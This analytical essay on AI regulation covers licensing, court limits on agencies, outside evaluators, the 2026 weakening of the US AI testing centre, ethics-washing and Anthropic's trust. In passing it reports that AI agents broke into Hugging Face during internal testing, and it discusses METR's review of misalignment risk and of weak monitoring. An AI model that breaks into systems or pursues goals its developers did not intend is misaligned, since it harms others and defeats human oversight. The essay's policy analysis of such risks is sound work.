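Governments usually address harms that money can't repair by requiring permission first, as they do with drugs. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law required the company to test it for safety. Officials could seize the bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required evidence that drugs worked.

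The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a similar agency for software in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew lessons from the FDA for general-purpose AI in *Safe before sale* (2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also told the US Senate in May 2023 that an agency should license the most capable models.

An approval system puts the burden of proof on the developer when the evidence is unclear. Under SB 53 a developer can release a model whose dangers nobody understands, as long as it publishes the required documents and follows its own framework. Under an approval system it would first have to show that the risk was acceptable, and a regulator that wasn't convinced could ask for more tests while the model stayed off the market. The regulator could also approve a model on conditions, for example that the developer withhold the model's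 most dangerous biological capabilities from the public.

There are serious objections to licensing. A company the size of Google can easily afford the testing, but a new competitor perhaps can't. Established developers might therefore welcome licensing because it keeps rivals out, which is a reason to be a little suspicious when they ask for it. The regulator also needs enough experts to judge every application, or its approval will mean little, and such experts are scarce.

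Delay matters more for AI than for most drugs. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in about ten months, after years of clinical trials. By then a frontier model would be two or three generations old. Delay also harms people, such as patients whom a better diagnostic tool would have helped. People blame a regulator for a bad approval much more often than for a slow one, so it will tend to be too cautious.

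The drug comparison also fits badly in some places. A drug trial tests a fixed substance on one condition, and doctors can count how many patients recover. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and customers connect it to new tools after its release. No test of a model's safety is as reliable as a clinical trial. Approval at release can also come too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing, so a rule that applied only at release would not have stopped them. To cover such cases, a regulator would have to approve large training runs or the use of models inside the company, which is much more intrusive.

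A narrower version avoids some of these problems. Only models above a set level of capability would need approval, and the regulator would consider only risks such as biological weapons or loss of control. The developer could go ahead if the regulator hadn't objected within a fixed period. Approval would still depend on imperfect tests, but so do developers' own decisions to release models. The case for requiring approval is stronger when anyone can download a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because no regulator can recall the copies.

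On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the US government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026)). The order imposes no licensing or pre-clearance (Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026)). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the White House shortened this after worries about competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The reviews can build on work by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body that already has voluntary agreements with major developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the agreements focus on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

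### What American courts would allow

If Congress created an AI regulator with compulsory powers, the courts would limit how far it could rely on its expertise. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), for example, the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of the law.

Suppose Congress told the regulator to test "frontier models" without defining them, and the regulator decided that the term covered a cheap model adapted from an expensive one. Before 2024, a judge who found this interpretation reasonable would probably have accepted it. Now the judge has to decide what the term means, and may give weight to the regulator's reasoning but doesn't have to follow it. The regulator keeps more freedom on questions of fact, such as whether a particular model can write malicious software. Congress can also authorize the regulator to define a term.

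In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. Requiring approval for every frontier model would almost certainly count as one, so a regulator couldn't base it on a general instruction to keep the public safe. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission can't fine people for securities fraud in its own tribunal, because they have a right to a jury. A federal AI regulator might therefore have to go to court for fines that the European Commission can impose itself.

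These rulings concern federal agencies, and state courts have their own rules. But the rulings still encourage legislators to write technical details into the law, as the three states did with the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A judge can easily apply a numerical threshold, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but these would take effect only if the legislature passed them.

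### Access by consent

For now, outsiders can see inside American AI companies mostly because the companies let them. This voluntary access has gone deeper than any of the three state laws requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have employee-like access at the company. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other research organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, so a warning about a model could come out after customers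 have started using it.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The daily work may be similar, but by law a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and obstructing them is a federal crime. METR's staff are at Anthropic under an agreement that no law requires the company to renew.

The arrangement has already produced a useful but uncomfortable result. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. In October METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training.

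That is only partly reassuring, because the conclusion weakens as models become more capable. METR could not establish that the models were free of dangerous goals, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A drug regulator would respond to such gaps by asking for more evidence before approving a product, but METR could only publish its opinion of models already in use.

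The review also shows why access to unredacted material matters. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of METR's review learn that the examples changed its opinion but can't judge them for themselves.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires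 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI told staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. A company needs some rules about what employees may share, because details of a model's weaknesses can help attackers, and even a well-meaning employee could do real damage by sending them to the wrong person. But the company that grants an evaluator access also decides what its employees may tell that evaluator and judges whether they broke the rules. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may answer evaluators'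 questions more guardedly.

The whistleblower protection in SB 53 may not protect employees who talk to an independent evaluator. It covers employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. They must also report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Independent evaluators aren't on that list, and a routine conversation about how well a monitoring system works may reveal neither a danger nor a breach. Illinois copied the list of recipients almost word for word, adding its own emergency agency. Either state could amend its law to protect what employees tell an evaluator their company has invited in, with an exception for details that would help an attacker.

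## Keeping the body independent after it is founded

Developers can limit what a testing body learns, but the government that founded it can do more harm. Ministers can leave the director's job empty, hold back the findings, let the budget shrink or give the work to another department. The engineers may keep their skills and legal powers, but no decisions depend on their work any more. In 2026 the US government did most of this to its own AI testing centre.

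### Pressure from companies and from politicians

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually get regulation because they want it, and that it mainly serves them. Suppose a weak safety rule saves ten companies $100 million each and costs 100 million people $10 each in extra risk. The total gain equals the total loss, but each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, while few people would lobby over $10. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be lower where trucks competed more directly with railways, which he took as a sign of the railways' influence.

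Economists use *capture* to mean the steering of a public body towards the interests of those it oversees. People often allege it when a regulator has simply made a decision they dislike. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that the accuser should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it. A testing body that drops a test a developer disliked hasn't been captured if the body's engineers had already found the test useless.

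Politicians can also undermine a body without any company asking them to. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained part of the reason in 1977. The policy that is best for a government to announce may not be the one it later wants to carry out. A government wants developers to expect punishment for skipping safety tests, so that they run the tests. But once a developer has released a popular model, and perhaps an election is near, punishing the developer looks politically risky. Developers can foresee this and may never take the threat seriously. Giving the decision to a body that ministers can't easily overrule makes the threat more believable. This is the theory of *credible commitment*, and it explains why a government might choose to give up some control.

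To include this effect in the earlier deterrence formula, let *s* be the chance that politicians still allow the body to enforce its rules when a breach comes to light. A developer that cares only about money then complies when *s* × *p* × *F* is greater than *G*. In the earlier European example, a 5.6% chance of detection was enough to deter a skipped test. If the developer thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that politicians will allow the fine, the chance of detection has to exceed 22%.

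The best evidence for the theory comes from central banks, and nobody has comparable figures for AI testing. Central banks are a good test because governments are tempted to cut interest rates before elections. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries in 1993 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no visibly slower growth. Critics such as Adam Posen replied that countries where powerful groups hate inflation may end up with both an independent bank and stable prices.

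### The American centre, 2023 to 2026

The US AI Safety Institute began in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. The department said the institute was set up "at the direction of President Biden", partly to support his executive order on AI. Congress had passed no law creating it. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models, and in January 2025 President Trump's administration revoked Biden's order, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project.

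In June 2025 the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name. The center continued the institute's testing, for which NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

CAISI's troubles started with the choice of a director in April 2026. The Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and then replaced him with Chris Fall. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through onboarding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published that July, reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of dislike of Anthropic.

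On 5 May the centre announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. Its older deals with OpenAI and Anthropic were still running but had been renegotiated to reflect the administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A few days later the announcement disappeared from the centre's website. CNN's sources said the White House had asked for its removal because it would conflict with a coming executive order, Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’*. The sources also said the White House told the centre to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings with other agencies.

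Trump signed the order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency the job of assessing models' hacking abilities through a classified process. The Commerce secretary is only consulted, through the head of NIST, and the order doesn't mention the centre. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

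NIST did still publish some findings. In July it released a preliminary assessment, made with the British institute, of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna quoted that assessment but complained that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). Under Trump's own AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study both and publish as appropriate.

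The centre also had little say when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on the technology and that his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. But the decision resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the tests apparently had little influence on it.

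On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. An official said the appointment had always been temporary. Khanna cites reports that the White House forced Fall out, and CyberScoop couldn't get further details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks.

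Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. After the order, the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in three years. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information.

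*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Trump had asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but his administration had not said how it would check that they complied.

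The administration describes all this as better coordination. A White House official told The Information that problems in working with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions are made. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier. Some people outside government think the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. Semafor also made a reasonable case for secrecy. It argued that early testing is valuable mainly because it gives the government a head start on what new models can do in cyberattack and defence, and that the government would want to keep this knowledge private.

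That is a good reason to withhold a working method of attack, but not to withhold findings about Chinese propaganda or to keep the government's AI testers out of meetings about AI. Concern about this came from the president's own party as well as his opponents. Budd (2026), a letter from a Republican senator, praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

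The evidence that industry captured the centre falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard. The president did listen to business leaders. But OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, publicly asked the government to strengthen it, and the administration had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two products. Stigler might answer that a company loses little by praising a tester with no power over it. Still, the known facts better fit a struggle between officials. The Wall Street Journal called the June order a win for the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director, and the cyber director was among those who told the centre to stop publishing. Rules about officials' shares and later jobs guard against influence from companies, so they would have done little here.

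### Which protections would have helped

The centre was independent only by custom, although the Associated Press calls it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department. Legislators can give a body at least five stronger protections.

A president cannot abolish a body founded by statute without Congress. On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If such a law had listed the centre's tasks, the White House could not lawfully have told the centre to stop performing them, but it could still have given the same tasks to the NSA and listened only to the NSA. As Transformer points out, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to heed the centre, and the bill would mostly give its current work more stability.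 A statute can also outlive the body it creates. Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972, stopped funding it in 1995 and never repealed the law.

The body also needs a protected budget. The centre gets $10 million a year from Congress, or about $15 million counting its share of a two-year government loan. The bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, but Congress would still have to vote the money separately. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it.

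Legislators could instead fund the body through a levy on developers. A charge of 0.1% on a company with $50 billion in revenue would raise $50 million, five times what Congress gives the centre. The body might then come to depend on the companies' goodwill, a complaint critics often make about the US drug regulator, which gets nearly half its budget from industry fees. Legislators can reduce this risk by fixing the rate in law, so that companies can't bargain over it. More money would have let the centre test more models in 2026, but it would still have had to obey the order to stop publishing.

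The classic protection for the person in charge is a fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. It might have saved Burns's job, but it would not have kept Fall if he did leave by choice. It also doesn't stop a government from leaving a post empty. To cover a vacancy, the statute needs a rule of succession, such as a deputy who takes over with full powers until the government appoints someone.

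In the United States, this protection has mostly gone. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overturning a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer protect the heads of any commission that wields executive power from being dismissed at will. Executive power includes making rules for private companies, judging cases against them and suing them. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition". The same day, it voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, keep her job while her case continues, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's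 power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

An American AI regulator therefore can't have both the authority to punish developers and a head who is protected from dismissal. A body that only tests and publishes might still have a protected head, since the court did not fully define executive power, though its language was broad. The engineers may also be easier to dismiss. The law professor Gillian Metzger, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), noted that the majority made no exception for the rules that protect ordinary civil servants.

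A duty to publish would probably have made the most difference in 2026. The law could require the centre to release each evaluation within, for example, 60 days, unless a named official certified in writing that a particular passage would help an attacker. A congressional committee would receive the full version. The White House would then have had to justify each omission, and it would have struggled to do so for the propaganda findings. However, companies that lend their models voluntarily may lend fewer if they expect bad publicity. A government can also avoid the duty by making sure that no evaluation is produced. In September 2022 the British chancellor announced large tax cuts without asking the official budget forecaster for a forecast, although the forecaster had offered one. Parliament later passed a law that requires the forecaster to report in such cases even if the government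 does not ask.

Review by courts and legislatures makes the other protections enforceable, but someone has to be able to start it. A company can usually sue over a decision that hurts it, but a citizen who never sees a safety report will struggle to show a judge any personal injury. American law does let anyone request government records and sue for them, with exceptions for classified material and trade secrets. Khanna asked Lutnick for answers by 1 September, but a letter from a member of the minority party has no legal force, and officials can ignore it if the majority doesn't want to issue a subpoena.

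A statute that set specific tasks and made publication the default would therefore have slowed the White House, made its actions more visible and opened them to challenge in court. None of the five protections would have made the president take the centre's advice. The British institute is also a reason for some caution about how much a statute matters, since it has none and has kept publishing under ministers who wanted it to. Legal protection matters most when politicians stop supporting the body, but that is also when they have most reason to look for a way round the law.

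### Keeping the experts answerable

Many people would object to making such a body hard to control. In his majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which Ballotpedia quotes, Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power answer to the public only if the president can dismiss them. Voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote that the idea of technical experts neutrally charting the nation's path soon looked "quaint". Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had built these agencies so that nonpartisan knowledge would guide their decisions.

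Roberts's side has a point about AI. Engineers can estimate how much a model would help someone make a weapon, but their expertise gives them no special right to decide for everyone else whether that risk is worth taking for a better cancer drug or to stay ahead of China. Insulated experts can also be wrong for years, and companies may even find them easier to capture if few politicians are watching them.

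But the argument depends on voters knowing what the president's officials did. If the centre finds a serious danger and the White House keeps the finding private, voters can't hold the president responsible for ignoring it, so White House control of the centre doesn't give the public control. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally wants less regulation, criticised the administration's closed-door approach on similar grounds, warning of abuse and cronyism, and said that Congress should write the rules instead.

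Some existing bodies address this worry by separating who sets the goal from who decides how to reach it. The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, currently 2%, and the bank chooses the interest rate to achieve it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter. The Treasury can overrule the bank in extreme economic circumstances, but it has to do so publicly, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it.

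An AI version would have the legislature set the acceptable level of risk, and an independent body test whether a model exceeds it and publish the result. A minister or president could still let the company go ahead, but only by signing and publishing an explanation. In the United States, this would probably be legally safer than protecting the body's director from removal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies' work. It also suggests that Congress could require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes a member of the minority party, before a commission acts. These rules prevent one party from controlling the commission alone, but they also allow a few members, or a Senate that confirms nobody, to stop it from acting.

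The separation is harder to maintain in AI than in monetary policy. Statisticians publish an inflation figure every month, and both sides broadly accept it. There is no agreed measure of the chance that a company will lose control of a model, so the experts who choose the tests also partly decide which dangers count.

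## Ethics-washing, and how to tell whether a body has real influence

The American testing centre had some influence and then lost most of it. Other bodies never have any, and critics suspect that some founders intend this. They call it *ethics-washing*, which means using ethical statements or bodies to look responsible, or to avoid regulation, without changing conduct. The charge is awkward for anyone who wants more institutions, because a powerless body can mislead the public more effectively than a list of principles can.

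### What the charge means

*Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) argued that policymakers had begun to treat ethics as the "easy" or "soft" alternative to regulation. Wagner describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had been at the centre of a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, which she blamed on the British government.

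In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta report the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger's view that ethics-washing is when companies join an ethical debate in order to postpone or prevent laws. ACT Wiki's *Ethics washing*, a reference page for corporate treasurers, also covers activity that delays laws, whether or not anyone intended it to. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, links the term to shallow appearances of ethical behaviour and to the use of "ethics" as a weapon in support of deregulation.

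The disagreement about motive matters because outsiders can rarely prove a motive. Suppose a company sets up a panel to review its hiring software, and the software turns out to discriminate. If managers hid the damaging test results from the panel while telling legislators that the panel made a law unnecessary, that was ethics-washing. If the panel saw the results and demanded a fix that didn't work, it was an honest failure. The managers may also have sincerely wanted help but given the panel only one hour a month and no data. The technologist Robin Berjon calls something close to this "ethicswishing", the belief that commitment and technical understanding are enough to make good ethical decisions.

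The rejected job applicants are no better off if the managers are sincere than if they are cynical. So it makes sense to ask first whether a body can change anything, and to accuse its founders of bad faith only when there is evidence of what they knew and whom they told.

### How a body can exist without mattering

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described the mechanism in 1977. Outsiders often can't judge how well an organisation does its work, so they check whether it has the departments and procedures expected of a respectable one. The organisation adopts these to gain legitimacy. But following them strictly would disrupt its work, so it keeps them separate from what it does day to day, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*.

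An AI company might set up an ethics board because customers and ministers expect one. The board meets every three months, while product teams decide on releases every week. Managers send the board a summary of each launch after they have set the date. The board's objections go to an executive whose bonus depends on the launch. The annual report gives the number of board meetings, and nobody outside the company asks how many launches changed. All this can happen without anyone lying, even if the board's members work very hard.

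Companies can gain from decoupling even when investors have money at stake. In the 1990s James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that many large American companies had announced plans to tie their chief executives' pay to long-term results but hadn't used them. Share prices tended to rise after the announcements anyway.

A new body can be more useful for ethics-washing than a list of principles. People know that principles are easy to publish, but a board with a retired judge and two professors looks more credible because it costs money and has its members' reputations behind it. Anyone can compare a published principle with what a company does, but a board usually meets in private, so outsiders can't tell whether it objected. A professor who joins may have to sign a confidentiality agreement and stop writing about the company. Ministers who would rather not legislate can say that they are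 waiting for the board's advice. Anyone who follows the advice to build institutions but does nothing more once a body is set up could therefore leave the public worse protected than before.

### Five questions

Wagner lists six minimum criteria for taking an ethical approach seriously:

- It involves outside groups early and regularly.
- It has independent external oversight.
- It explains how people reached their decisions.
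- It uses a stable list of standards and can justify the choice.
- It doesn't replace fundamental rights.
- It makes clear what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

These are sensible, but a company could meet all six with a board that has never delayed a product, since "oversight" need not include any power. The theory of decoupling suggests asking about power more directly:

1. What can the body stop?
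2. Who can dissolve it, overrule it or replace its members?
3. What can it see?
4. Can it publish without consent?
5. Has it ever changed a costly decision?

Each of the first four questions covers one way managers can make a body irrelevant. They can take the real decisions elsewhere, close the body when it becomes inconvenient, show it only summaries, or keep its objections private. Outsiders can answer these questions on the day the body opens, provided its founding documents are public.

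Answering the last question requires a track record. The question includes the word "costly" because a company can let its board win on matters the company doesn't care about, such as cancelling a product with no orders. The question can also be unfair to a good body, which may have no vetoes on record because managers drop reckless plans they expect it to veto.

A body can have real influence without having a good answer to every question. The right to publish can partly make up for lacking the power to stop something, but a body with neither can only try to persuade.

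The table applies the questions to four bodies. Three of them have closed or collapsed.

| | Google's advisory council (2019) | EU High-Level Expert Group (2018–2020) | Axon's AI ethics board (2018–2022) | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (since 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can it stop? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | No general veto over releases, but it elects most of the board and must approve some risk reports |
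| Who can dissolve or overrule it? | Google | European Commission | Axon | Founders and employees acting together, on one reading |
| What can it see? | It never met | Mostly members' own knowledge | Product plans before launch | At least the reports it must approve |
| Can it publish without consent? | Untested | Members spoke freely to the press | Yes, in practice | Untested |
| Has it changed a costly decision? | No | Perhaps, through later law | Yes | No known case |

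### Google's council and the EU's expert group

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. Employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people. More than 2,000 signed a petition for her removal. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

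The row was about who should sit on the council, but no choice of members would have given it the power to stop a product. Employees had more influence than the council on decisions that lost Google business, although nobody had given them a mandate. A year earlier, their protests had led Google to let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage lapse. Calling the council ethics-washing would still go too far, because Google closed it before anyone could see how the company would use it.

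The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI did finish its work, and it is harder to judge. Its 52 members spent nine months on the ethics guidelines that the Commission published in April 2019. In *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, Klöver and Fanta count 23 members from companies and another three from industry lobbies, compared with four experts in ethics. They also report that the Commission refused a request for the members' declarations of independence because they contained personal data.

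Metzinger was a member. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to define "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. They held workshops and proposed several, including scoring citizens, identifying people by facial recognition, researching autonomous weapons, and using AI systems that hide that they are AI. Industry members pressed for the term to be removed, and the final text has "tensions" to weigh up instead of prohibitions. In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated".

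Academics as well as companies pushed for cuts. A section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming independent of people, shrank to a footnote after Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave if it stayed. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best document in the world on the subject.

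The group had no veto, and the Commission was free to ignore its advice. Two of the group's ethicists complained in 2020 that the Commission had ignored it in its White Paper on AI (Tagesspiegel Background, *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*). Yet much of what industry had removed reappeared in the group's later recommendations and in EU law. In June 2019 the group's second report recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans social scoring, restricts the police's use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires companies to let people know when they are talking to a machine. Of the four red lines above, only the one on autonomous weapons has no counterpart in the Act, which doesn't cover military AI. The Act's preamble also cites the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

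The group wasn't solely responsible for the law or its bans. Members of the European Parliament and campaigners fought for the bans, and Ursula von der Leyen had promised a law on AI before she became president of the Commission. Metzinger's complaint about delay also still stands. Klöver and Fanta report that the group interrupted its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, and the Commission didn't propose a law until April 2021. Without the group, the Commission might have proposed a law sooner, or one with fewer bans.

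### Axon's ethics board

Axon, an American company, sells Taser stun guns and body cameras to the police. In 2018 it set up an outside board to advise it on AI. The board had no veto, but it saw some products while Axon was still planning them, and it could publish its advice.

In June 2019 Axon's ethics board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, because the technology was not reliable enough and worked less well for some groups. Axon agreed. This was a real concession, since many police forces might have bought the feature, though Axon had no finished product to withdraw.

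Axon's relationship with its ethics board broke down over drones. In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to put in schools. Board members had pleaded with the company not to go ahead, and they criticised the plan publicly. Within days Axon paused the project, and nine members resigned.

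The board's public objections helped to stop Smith after it had failed to persuade him in private. But a board can draw publicity through a mass resignation only once, because hardly anyone is left to object afterwards. The 2019 decision didn't last either. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that match faces against a watch list.

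### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Trust has much more formal power than the other three bodies. It holds a special share that lets its trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, choose directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees would start by choosing one director out of five and work up to a majority. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, the Trust elects and removes a majority of the board but has no vote on other matters that go to stockholders generally.

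For three years outsiders could not check how secure this power was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. As late as 7 October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) could only presume that some large majority of shareholders could dissolve it. The October filing finally included the trust agreement.

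The Trust has little direct control over releases. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a risk assessment, and the resulting plan to develop or release a model, are adequate. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. This one exception is well chosen, because "our rivals will do it anyway" is the argument most likely to weaken a safety promise in a race. In other cases the Trust would have to act through directors, and replacing directors probably takes longer than releasing a model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), hadn't seen any explicit requirement that management defer to the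 board on such a release.

Control of the board is also more evenly split than "a majority" suggests. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the seven co-founders elect the other three through a single share with 50.1% of the vote, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. But for one of the Trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice of director, or its removal of that director without cause, and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. So the founders and the Trust can each fill three seats on their own, while the seventh may depend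 on employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

Few outsiders could sue to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma reports that shareholders must first hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year. Even if those shares made up only half the company, a 10% stake in them would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

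Another weakness is the trustees' lack of expertise in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks designed for good governance, not AI safety. Its four current members are a global-health executive, a national-security specialist, a former head of the US Federal Reserve and a physicist, and one seat is empty. They would need someone else to tell them whether a model was dangerous. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could tell them, if the trustees ask.

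Even so, the Trust is not a sham. Its power to choose directors is real and has no expiry date, and the filing states plainly that investors will have almost no control. But the Trust is not known to have delayed a release or publicly opposed the company. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

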